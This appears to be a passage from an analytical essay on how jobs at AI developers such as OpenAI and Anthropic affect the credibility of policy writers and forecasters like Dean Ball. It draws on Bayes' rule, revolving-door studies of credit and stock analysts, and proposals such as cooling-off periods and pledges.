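He also did not expect to disagree with OpenAI very sharply. After years of conversations with its leaders, he believed they shared many of his objectives and values, and he gave this as a reason for taking the job. When he agrees with OpenAI, readers therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the job has changed his mind.

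### The dispute over Kimi K3

Ten days after Ball started work, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would let anyone download K3, run it on their own computers and adapt it. K3 beat the best public American models in one coding test at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

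OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest at stake. American companies were rapidly adopting cheap Chinese models, and some investors had begun to doubt the staying power of OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepared to go public, according to *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

Ball posted a long reaction on X on 17 July. He called open-weight models "decelerationist", meaning they slow AI down, because developers who cannot charge much for their models cannot pay for the next ones. He thought a world relying mainly on such models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service, which he called a "dystopian hellscape".

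He expected the Trump administration to decide that its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk around the use of open-weight Chinese models" (News Anyway, *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3*, 2026). Agencies would not need to ban the models. The Federal Reserve, for example, could issue a bulletin saying that Chinese models might contain backdoors, and banks would stay away.

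David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested that Ball was confessing to a "regulatory capture strategy", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it, in this case by keeping out cheaper competitors. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported both attacks and the correction Ball posted the same weekend. Ball said he had been predicting "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", not endorsing it, and that he supported open-source AI up to the point where it became too dangerous. He and OpenAI both said that his comments were not company positions.

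Many readers had taken the post as a proposal. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* reported that Ball was calling for regulation, and Newcomer's *High stakes battle over China policy* said he "expected (wanted?)" the government to act. Ball's wording invited this reading, since calling a policy a government's best strategy sounds like recommending it. Sacks was also inclined to read the post as a confession, having already warned of "companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement published by Axios.

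The record mostly supports Ball's version. Over the previous year, officials had considered trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order against Chinese developers, but disagreement inside the administration had stopped them. One idea, an advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director, closely resembled the mechanism he described. Ball had worked in the White House for part of that year and may have known about the idea. Within days of his post, news broke that the administration was considering a much blunter order against Chinese open models than anything he had described.

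But the forecast could also work as advice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended Ball in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, said the prediction was also a "subtle hint" about how the White House could discourage Chinese models if it decided it had to. Officials read Ball because he wrote much of their AI plan, so his forecasts can affect the decisions they predict. If officials acted on the hint, his employer would gain, whatever he intended.

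Ball still lost some of his freedom, although there is no sign that OpenAI broke its promise not to edit him. Mowshowitz reports that critics treated the posts as official OpenAI communications and answered them by pointing to his employer. Ball then explained publicly what he could no longer do in his new job. Mowshowitz expects him to stop sharing such posts in the same way, partly because hostile replies drowned out the useful ones, which had been one reason he posted.

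### Essays and interviews since August

In June, Ball expected to publish two or three newsletter posts a month. By 20 August he was apologising to subscribers for a long break after an eventful first six weeks. He returned with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), an essay that launched his team's blog on OpenAI's website. He renamed the blog, originally called AI Futures, to avoid confusion with Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

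A note above the essay says the views are its author's and not necessarily OpenAI's, and Hyperdimensional carried the same disclaimer for subscribers. The note is fair to other employees, who may disagree with him, but it also lets OpenAI take credit for hosting a good essay while disowning a bad one.

The essay is about the concentration of power. Ball argues that governments have always needed soldiers to enforce their will and taxpayers to fund them, and that AI could make both unnecessary, leaving ordinary people with nothing to bargain with. He writes that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy, an unexpected position for an agent of the "duopoly" that Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of forming. But he also rejects radical decentralisation, because it could let any malicious person do enormous harm. This is a respectable argument, and it also favours the closed models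 that OpenAI sells. Most of the essay's principles are too general to conflict with OpenAI's interests.

Ball's statements in September seem to go further against his employer's interests. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which developers' employees asked governments to work out how to slow AI development if necessary. In an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, he suggested that companies might hold back advances in AI's intelligence for six to twelve months while they worked on making models easier to monitor. He declined to say, as an OpenAI employee, what America's posture towards China should be, but then said, "speaking as a private citizen", that an arms race benefits nobody.

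Within days he was less careful. Exame (2026) reports an X post in which he wrote that it was time to end the era of the AI race. He argued that human experts either could no longer guarantee that the most advanced systems would not do dangerous things or would soon be unable to, so it would be madness to race towards machines nobody could control. He asked whether he was supposed to envy another country for building them faster.

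Ball's argument did not contradict his employer, though a company that makes its money by staying ahead seems unlikely to welcome it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the same week that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with its rivals. A slowdown that applied to every developer would also do less harm to OpenAI, which was near the front, than to a company trying to catch up.

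In October Ball gave the Harvard lecture that became *The Silent Consensus*. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said he despised the AI industry's unspoken belief that machines will inevitably take over the running of society. He conceded that he might be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go. The Crimson reports no criticism of a particular OpenAI decision, and the August essay and September interview contain none. Criticising such a decision would be a harder test of his independence than criticising the industry's ideas.

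### Selection and influence

An employee may agree with an employer because of selection or influence. Selection means the person already shared the employer's views, and the company hired them or they accepted the job partly for that reason. Influence means the job changed what they believe or are willing to say. The best way to tell the two apart is to compare what someone wrote before and after the hire, which Ball's long public record makes possible.

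| Subject | Before he joined OpenAI | After he joined |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The AI Action Plan, which he drafted in 2025, encouraged them | Supports them until AI becomes too dangerous; argues that they reduce investment in new models |
| The AI race | Publicly rejected the metaphor after leaving the White House | Called for an end to the race |
| Concentration of power | Worried about AI companies worth $50 trillion, in an interview with Robert Wiblin | Calls it the largest long-run risk; warns against radical decentralisation too |

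His positions on the race and on concentrated power predate the job. He told Berruezo that he had never liked the Action Plan's title, *Winning the Race*, and would change it if he could change one thing.

Open-weight models are the difficult case because they compete with the products of Ball's employer. His July post relied on a premise he had already used in a June essay, that developers need high profits on their newest models to finance the next ones. Willison (2026) quotes the June essay, which was about government limits on releases. In it, Ball argued that developers make their money in the few months after releasing a model, before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved customers.

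The June essay is a poor baseline for Ball's earlier views, though, because he had already accepted the job when Willison quoted it on 26 June and had been thinking about joining a developer for months. The Action Plan is a better baseline, but he wrote it for the president, so it may not match his private opinions exactly. Mowshowitz writes that the Kimi post was "entirely consistent" with what Ball had said publicly and privately before the hire. Mowshowitz is sympathetic to Ball, but he knew Ball's views before Ball joined OpenAI.

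Nathan Lambert, who has built open models himself, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Ball personally supports open models "but now works at OpenAI". He agrees with Ball that open models cut closed developers' profits and so slow their investment, but he thinks this is good for society because it spreads AI's benefits more widely and gives everyone more time. Since Lambert has the opposite interest and still accepts the economics, readers can take that part of the argument seriously without trusting Ball. The two disagree about whether the slowdown is bad, and an OpenAI employee's judgment deserves more suspicion on that question.

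Selection therefore explains most of Ball's positions. OpenAI's influence is easier to see in his emphasis and caution. In 2025 his government plan promoted open models, while his first widely read post as an OpenAI employee was about the damage they do to companies like OpenAI. He would have commented on Kimi's release in any job, so it is hard to say how much of this change is due to his employer.

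A writer hired for views they already held has not sold out, but the hire can still skew public debate. Suppose ten policy writers are evenly divided over open models, and a developer hires two of the five who want limits. Nobody has changed their mind or said anything insincere. But the company has given two people on one side a salary, a staff and a prominent website, while the other side has the same resources as before.

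### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how a speaker's job affects the strength of their statements as evidence. A reader starts with some odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the statement's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the statement is not evidence for or against the claim.

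In an illustrative example, a reader thinks it 50% likely that a developer's safety tests would catch a dangerous model. An outside researcher would endorse the tests 80% of the time if they worked and 20% of the time if they did not. The endorsement is four times as likely if the tests work, so it moves the reader's odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80%. An employee would endorse working tests even more reliably, but would also endorse most faulty ones, so the employee's endorsement would raise the reader's estimate less.

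| What the reader hears | Chance if the tests work | Chance if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider endorses the tests | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% that they work |
| An employee endorses them | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% that they work |
| An employee says they do not work | 2% | 16% | 8 | 89% that they do not |
| An employee says nothing | 8% | 24% | 3 | 75% that they do not |

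An employee's criticism of the developer is strong evidence because it goes against the employee's own interest, and employees hardly ever make such criticism when nothing is wrong. Their silence is also evidence, but only if the reader knows that they were free to speak. Under OpenAI's secret exit agreements, former employees were about as likely to stay silent whether or not something was wrong, so their silence was almost no evidence either way.

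When a trusted outsider takes a job at the developer, the likelihood ratio of their endorsement of its tests falls from 4 to 1.5. Three employees' endorsements have a combined ratio of about 3.4, so it takes four to persuade the reader at least as much as one outsider. Even four are enough only if they reach their opinions independently, which colleagues rarely do.

The calculation also shows why it matters when someone formed a view. What Ball wrote about the AI race before OpenAI approached him still counts as an outsider's opinion. Repeating it as an employee adds little evidence, but it doesn't weaken what he wrote earlier. A reader deciding how far to trust him on a subject will often learn more from his old newsletters than from guessing at his motives.

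### Are warnings marketing?

In September 2026, many people did not treat AI employees' warnings that their own industry might kill everyone as persuasive statements against interest. Jacob Coxon had insisted in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post drew 142 million views on X within days, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people widely took Evan Hubinger's post supporting Coxon, which estimated the risk of extinction, as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing shortly before a share sale. These readings imply opposite things about Anthropic's interests, since a mistake would hurt the company and marketing would help it.

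Richard Seymour argues most strongly that warnings about AI are marketing, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He says that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that the warnings distract people from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio, a professor of communication, takes a milder view in *AI might ‘kill us all.’ That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks can be real, but thinks a sincere warning can still advertise the product, because it implies that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely deal with someone's work emails.

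Serazio's version is harder to rebut because it does not require anyone to be lying. Under Bayes' rule, too, the speaker's intentions matter less than how often people would issue such warnings if the danger were small. If the warnings help the company, even by accident, they belong in the table with the employee's endorsement rather than with the criticism.

Even a small suspicion that a warning is good for the company's business makes it much weaker evidence. Under the same illustrative figures, a reader who starts out 50% sure that AI is seriously dangerous should become 89% sure after an employee's warning, if the reader is certain that such warnings hurt the company. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that they are good for business should end up only 75% sure, and at a 50% chance, only 63% sure. The drop is large because companies put out messages that help them much more readily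 than employees make damaging admissions.

The warnings caused political trouble for developers. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Ted Cruz, a loud advocate of beating China, said that guardrails were needed. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings would be a "massive failure" as marketing, because they are so likely to bring hearings and pauses just when companies need growth to justify their valuations. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was harming society had risen three points since August, to 39%. That rise is about the size of the poll's sampling error,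 so it is weak evidence about the effect of one week's warnings.

The warnings did not hurt Anthropic's listing two months later, and by then Congress had passed nothing that made the company slow down. The harm to developers has therefore been mostly political so far.

The public is more trusting than the critics. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September. About half thought that AI executives believed their own warnings of extinction, and 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy. The question was about executives, who have much more to gain from a company's success than most of the researchers who spoke out that month.

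A claim that AI may become powerful enough to kill everyone flatters the product, and Serazio's joke about emails applies to it. The joke does not apply to Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and that companies kept building partly because of commercial pressure, as Nolan reported. An admission that a product's makers cannot control it does not help sell it, so these statements are much better candidates for the high ratio than any estimate of the chance of doom.

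They are also about things the speakers were in a position to know. Hubinger can see whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence, but not how likely extinction is, and Big Technology calls such estimates guesswork made to look mathematical. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but took seriously his description of how people think inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts, whether they promote AI or fear it, and ignore outside critics. Her complaint is fair when applied to extinction, but weaker when applied to what goes on inside a developer.

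People outside the companies had similar fears before this argument began. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, the think tank whose workshop inspired Kokotajlo's forecast, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. These results make it hard to believe that developers invented the fears to sell software, though they don't prove the fears right.

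Leaving a developer also changes the speaker's interests. Coxon gave up his job, but Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, although this does not make their warnings false. Hubinger and Marks stayed, so they had little to gain from those opportunities and more to lose at work. Marks wrote that he was speaking in a personal capacity, as Ball does on OpenAI's blog, but Marks did so while criticizing the companies he was writing about.

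### What insiders add and what the public loses

Molly Kinder worries about economists joining developers because, as she told Tiku, "There isn't an endless bench of experts". She also said that lawmakers were reluctant to act without more data, while economists' predictions were "all over the map". In such a situation, a few people whom everyone trusts could have a great deal of influence. In the illustrative model, when one of them joins a developer, the ratio of their endorsement falls from 4 to 1.5.

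The companies reply that insiders inform the debate. Jack Clark and Google have made arguments about better data, and Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, wrote that his team publishes quickly so that policymakers can act "while the window for making decisions is still open". Axios adds in their favour that developers' staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot see.

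Better knowledge can make up for some bias. Suppose an insider with access to the test results would endorse working tests 95% of the time. Their endorsement is then stronger evidence than the outsider's if they endorse faulty tests less than about 24% of the time, since 95 divided by 24 is roughly 4, the outsider's ratio. An insider who endorses faulty tests 60% of the time, like the employee in the table, provides much weaker evidence even with perfect access to the data. Whether the companies' reply holds therefore depends on how often their staff would let a bad result pass and whether the company would let them publish one.

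Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He compared their position to working on climate change at Exxon. He did not much blame the companies, because they were "not in the business of truth-telling", but he considered the restrictions a loss to society. He would not name the companies, so readers cannot check his account. He is also an interested party, because he chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and by employees of other AI companies, although complaining about corporate censorship does not obviously serve his backers.

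Ball's arrangement avoids the censorship Carson describes, but it gives the public little that it lacked before. He is free to publish his opinions on China, open models and the future of government, but he could have published all of them from his think tank with more credibility. Only an insider can offer knowledge of the company, and Ball's terms don't let him publish the confidential part. He told Berruezo that OpenAI should keep the US government candidly informed of what it sees in its newest models. Hubinger's sentence about the missing plan for superintelligence did give the public some insider knowledge.

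## How the prospect of a job affects researchers still outside

Readers can find out that Ball works for OpenAI and Carlsmith for Anthropic. A researcher who only hopes to work for a developer has no such job to disclose, but the hope may already affect what they publish.

### What a possible job rewards

A researcher who hopes to work for an AI developer has a reason to soften criticism, since managers may not want to hire someone who has embarrassed the company. They also have a reason to study whatever developers want studied. Acting on either reason distorts what the public learns. But a developer that needs good forecasts will look for people who make them, so the researcher also has a reason to be accurate, which improves what the public learns. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

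Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, built a small model of the good effect, using credit analysts who may move from a rating agency to an investment bank. The bank sees an analyst's measured accuracy, which equals ability times effort plus luck, and hires everyone above a fixed standard. The analyst works harder until

cost of a little more effort = rise in the chance of a job offer × value of the job

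Analysts have a reason to try harder when the job is worth more and when extra effort clearly improves their measured accuracy. Kempf calls this the human capital view of such moves. On the rival quid pro quo view, employers hire people who have done them favours. If friendly ratings raise the chance of an offer, an analyst has a reason to supply them until the damage to conscience and reputation outweighs the gain. Higher pay at AI developers should therefore strengthen both the motive to be accurate and the motive to be friendly, and the net effect depends on which of these the developers reward when hiring.

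### Casper's account and his pledge

Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that merely knowing that companies are hiring can narrow researchers' agendas and policy recommendations. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said that most people on that floor had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic". In the summer of 2026, Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, said that "I'm going to join Anthropic" had become a running joke in academia, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

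Casper worked among his colleagues, so his account is good evidence of their ambitions, but not of whether those ambitions changed their papers. Someone who daydreams about a job at Anthropic may publish exactly what they would have published otherwise. Casper also has a small personal stake, since his own independence is more valuable if other researchers seem compromised.

In May 2026 he wrote on social media that he would never work for a Big Tech company. His profile at Harvard Kennedy School repeats the pledge and adds that he has never signed a non-disparagement agreement. The second statement is informative because OpenAI's old exit terms barred people who had signed such an agreement from mentioning it, while those who had not signed were free to say so.

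Casper's pledge means giving up a future salary from AI developers, but he has not ruled out depending on them in other ways. He told Tiku that he would be open to money from Anthropic or another developer if it reached him through a third party, citing the uncertainty over federal funding for science. He finds it hard to do AI research "without ever touching something that's questionable".

### The search for direct evidence

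No known study measures whether AI researchers go easier on developers they hope to join. The closest study is about how much they publish. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows the careers of 150,000 computer scientists and examines about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers, so the economists could compare accepted and rejected authors whose papers had received similar scores.

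Having an AI paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Big companies thus reward published AI research, which gives students who want the option of joining one a reason to write about AI instead of another branch of computer science.

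Miserocchi and colleagues also found that researchers who later joined these companies had sharply increased their output beforehand, especially in AI. They could not tell whether the companies had picked people whose output was already rising or the researchers had published more in the hope of an offer. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found no such rise before the move among academics who left for industry, relative to academics who changed universities. The evidence that researchers work harder in anticipation of a job is mixed, and neither study examines what the researchers wrote about the companies in their papers.

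Researchers could in principle test directly whether the prospect of a job changes what people write. They could take what each recruit wrote about their future employer in the two years before the move, and compare it with what the recruit wrote about other developers and with what similar people who never joined wrote. But there are only about half a dozen central cases, which is too few for statistics. The larger group of professors who have joined developers includes many mathematicians and physicists who had never written about AI companies.

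### Analysts who joined the companies they judged

Economists have studied this problem in finance, where analysts publish dated judgments about named companies and some later go to work for them. In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2019) found that stock analysts in their last year before joining a company they covered shifted their earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations in ways that suggest they were courting the future employer. Kempf reports that an earlier version of the study found that they also became more pessimistic about other companies, which would make the future employer look better.

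Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for firms they had rated. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to other agencies' ratings, and their ratings became less informative when checked against the market's view of the firms' credit. The economists found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other firms, so general optimism cannot explain the result. An analyst might praise a company and want to work there because they sincerely admire it, but that praise can still mislead investors.

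Kempf's (2019) own evidence is more encouraging. It covers 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securitised debt (debt backed by pools of loans such as mortgages). A separate team at Moody's adjusts ratings afterwards, so Kempf could measure an analyst's accuracy by how much correction the ratings later needed. Of these analysts, 27% went on to join a prestigious investment bank. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 78% more likely to get such a job, a rise of 5.5 percentage points.

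Good analysts might do good work whether or not banks are hiring, so Kempf tested whether the prospect of a bank job itself improved their work. Kempf looked at sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and at departures by colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of debt. Both made a bank job more likely for reasons unrelated to the analyst's own work. When the likelihood rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

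Kempf also found that rating one bank's deals generously made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, although being generous in general did not help. The study compares analysts only with their colleagues, so it would not detect leniency shared by a whole agency. Ratings of securitised debt were badly inflated before the 2008 financial crisis, but Kempf blames the inflation mainly on other causes, such as issuers paying for their own ratings. The limitation matters for Casper's floor at MIT because, if nearly everyone there imagines working for the same employer, comparing colleagues would show nothing wrong.

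In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik studied what brokerage houses reward by following about 12,000 stock analysts at some 600 houses from 1983 to 2000 and recording who moved to more or less prestigious firms. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were usually more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up.

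Employers in that study therefore rewarded both accuracy and optimism. Accuracy mattered less when analysts covered shares that their own firm was selling to investors. It also mattered less during the internet share boom of 1996 to 2000, and there is weaker evidence that optimism mattered more.

Kempf suggests that studies of such moves disagree because they count different moves. Economists who look only at people joining an organisation they have recently dealt with tend to find favouritism. Patent examiners, for example, grant more patents to the firms that later hire them. Economists who count every move into an industry tend to find that it rewards skill or toughness, as when private law firms hire the harsher lawyers from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the Moody's analysts hired by banks had not rated their new employer's products in the previous year, so their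 best strategy was to look competent to everyone.

### What carries over to AI forecasting

The encouraging result depends on conditions that AI forecasting mostly lacks.

| | Credit analyst | Stock analyst | AI forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Whether a debt will be repaid | A company's earnings | When AI will reach some ability, and what follows |
| Outcome arrives | Over the life of the debt, with corrections on the way | Usually within a year or so | Often after several years |
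| Who keeps score | A separate team at the agency | Databases of past forecasts | Mostly the forecasters themselves |
| Likely employers | Many banks, most not recently rated | Many brokerage houses, and covered companies | A few developers, all of which the forecasts concern |

The last row is the most worrying. A credit analyst who is harsh about one bank can still impress a dozen others, but someone who writes about the future of AI usually writes about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies most likely to offer them a job. The finance studies find favouritism when analysts rate their likely future employers in this way.

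The motive for accuracy is also weaker when outcomes take a long time to arrive. Suppose a job at a developer would be worth an extra $3 million to a forecaster. A year of careful work raises the chance of an offer by 3 percentage points, which is worth $90,000, while softening a few criticisms raises it by 2 points, which is worth $60,000. If few of the predictions can be checked yet, luck and reputation might double the spread in candidates' apparent accuracy. Under Kempf's model, the reward for careful work would then halve to $45,000, provided the developer hires the same share of candidates as before. Softening the criticisms would now be worth more than careful work, even though the forecaster is no less honest and the job is worth no more.

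OpenAI, for example, hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, when nobody could yet check most of it. The company therefore cannot have hired him for a proven record on the later years.

Scenarios are especially hard to score. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review of Kokotajlo's later scenario by a forecaster who had helped with its timelines, lists many parallels with real events but admits that its writer can't measure how many details were right or how close they came. Tournaments on shorter questions are scored, and Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A developer that wanted accurate forecasters could hire from such lists, and doing so visibly would give other forecasters a better reason to be accurate.

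The direction of any distortion is harder to predict than in finance, where companies like high ratings and high target prices. Anthropic hired Carlsmith even though he thought AI might well destroy humanity's future, so a researcher who hopes to work there has little reason to play down the danger of AI. The researcher might instead be tempted to say little about Anthropic in particular, or to concentrate on dangers that Anthropic already talks about, and a reader checking only for optimism would miss both.

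### How many researchers move to industry

Many AI researchers have a realistic prospect of a job in industry. Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US Census data on pay and employment for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. During the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. For those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021. At that rate, about half of a group of young academics would leave within ten years.

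About 70% of the academics who left for industry stayed there over the following five years. Compared with academics who moved between universities, they published about 65% fewer papers a year, earned 63% more and took out far more patents. In 2021, the best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million, against $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in academia, both in 2015 dollars and excluding unexercised share options.

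In these figures, "industry" covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks, so many of the people who left did not join an AI developer. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Miserocchi and colleagues followed careers up to 2023 and counted only Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM as top firms. They found that the share of new computer science PhDs working at one of these firms three years after graduating rose from 5% to 11% between 2005 and 2020, while the share in academia fell from 61% to 47%.

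In a more recent but cruder count, The Atlantic found more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in July 2026, according to TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), and observers thought the true number was higher.

张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who have taken leave to join AI developers to stay at those companies. Gonzalez's reason is that it is painful to give up the computing power there and return to a university laboratory that has very little.

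### Why forecasting loses more

Computer science can replace many of the people it loses. Miserocchi and colleagues put the number of new doctorates in computer science and electrical engineering at about 4,000 a year in the United States alone. They still estimate that moves to the top companies reduce the number of publicly available AI papers by about 1,000 a year, but caution that this figure depends on how much the researchers would otherwise have written.

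No comparable system trains people to write detailed forecasts of AI. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, lists four researchers including him. FutureSearch's review names five forecasters who studied and adapted the AI 2027 models. If Kokotajlo is right that dozens more people could do this work, the field lacks published forecasts rather than talent. Developers compete for the same people, and Kinder's worry about the short supply of trusted economists applies even more strongly to AI forecasters.

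Forecasters are also more useful in a group than alone, because they correct one another. In April 2025 FutureSearch's forecasters expected superhuman coders to take until about 2032, while the AI 2027 forecasters expected them sooner. Superhuman coders are AI systems that can do any programming task as well as an AI developer's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. By January 2026 Lifland had moved his forecast to early 2032 and Kokotajlo had moved his to late 2029. In April 2026 both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, partly because AI agents were improving faster than they had assumed, and FutureSearch's reviewer moved from 2032 to 2031. Anyone could see who had changed their mind and why. If a developer had hired one side and restricted what it published, the public would have lost access to that side's forecasts and could not have followed the debate.

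Hiring can also shift the average opinion of those who remain. Suppose five independent forecasters expect an AI milestone in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032 and 2034. The median is 2030. The two who expect it soonest have the strongest reason to want to work where it happens. If they join developers and stop publishing, the median of the remaining three is 2032, although no one has learned anything new about AI.

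### Who pays the people who stay outside

The AI Futures Project is a US charity funded entirely by donations and grants. Its researchers therefore face no publication review and hold no equity in their employer, but the project still has a financial tie to AI. It discloses on its website that its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. Vollmer works on communications and operations, not forecasting, so the tie is weaker than it would be for a forecaster.

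Industry money can reach researchers less visibly through donations. The project accepts gifts through donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without telling the recipient who they are. Staff at Anthropic have pledged a great deal of equity to charity, and nonprofits that study AI are natural recipients. A forecaster who depends on grants may one day depend on Anthropic's share price, as its employees do. There is no evidence that this has changed any forecast. Casper's willingness to take developers' money through a third party raises the same difficulty, although a good intermediary can help by choosing projects without the donor's involvement.

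University and government posts avoid most of this, but public money is uncertain in the United States, as Casper pointed out, and academic pay is far below what developers offer. Independent researchers therefore usually choose between a lower salary and a donor with their own interests.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops someone from joining an organisation for a fixed time after judging it. Governments impose such limits on some officials. Kempf argues that a broad ban on credit analysts joining investment banks would remove much of their incentive to do good work, and that a narrower rule, covering only the banks an analyst has recently rated, would preserve more of it.

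A cooling-off rule that covers only the developers a person's work concerns suits model evaluators well. A METR employee who has just reviewed Anthropic's risk report could agree not to work for Anthropic for a year and still be free to join a university or another developer. For forecasters and policy writers, the same rule would cover every major developer, because their work concerns all of them. They also often have no employer who could impose it.

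A waiting period before joining a developer would be difficult to enforce, even for evaluators. California, where METR is based, voids most contract terms that stop people from taking another job. An organisation there could instead pay a bonus to staff who stay away from developers for a year after leaving, or developers could promise not to recruit people who have recently evaluated them. The bonus would have to be large, because a one-year delay could cost someone at the very top of the field about $1.5 million, based on the pay gap that Akcigit and colleagues found.

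Finance also has a less burdensome rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made US rating agencies disclose when an analyst moves to an organisation they helped to rate, and review the analyst's earlier work for that organisation. A think tank or evaluator could do the same whenever a researcher leaves for a developer, by having a colleague reread what the researcher wrote about the company in the previous year. Researchers could still take the job, but those who expected the review would have less to gain from flattery. The rule would work poorly for someone like Ball, whose newsletter has no institution behind it to conduct the review.

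### Pledges and better pay outside

A public pledge like Casper's doesn't depend on an employer or a law, and breaking it would be embarrassing because anyone could quote it. It is also some evidence that the person isn't strongly tempted by developers' offers, since those who are most tempted are the least likely to make it. But the pledge is easiest for the people who need it least. An assistant professor at Harvard gives up money and computing power but keeps a prestigious post. A doctoral student who made the same promise might be giving up most of the good jobs in the field, and publishing improves job prospects at big companies most for students and postdoctoral researchers.

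Casper's wording is also ambiguous. "Big tech" clearly includes Google, but it's less clear whether it includes a new developer with a hundred staff. A pledge for a limited time would be easier to keep and to check. For example, a forecaster could promise not to accept any job or payment from an AI developer for two years after publishing a forecast, and renew the promise with each new forecast. More people would probably make such a promise than a lifelong one.

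Better pay outside AI developers addresses the cause of the problem. In Kempf's equation, it reduces the value of moving, which weakens the motive to flatter developers. It also weakens the motive to be accurate, so a funder should put part of the money into prizes for forecasts that prove right, with enough short-range questions that the first prizes are paid within a year. Closing the gap between the top academic and industry salaries for ten forecasters would cost about $15 million a year, which is a lot for a charity to raise.

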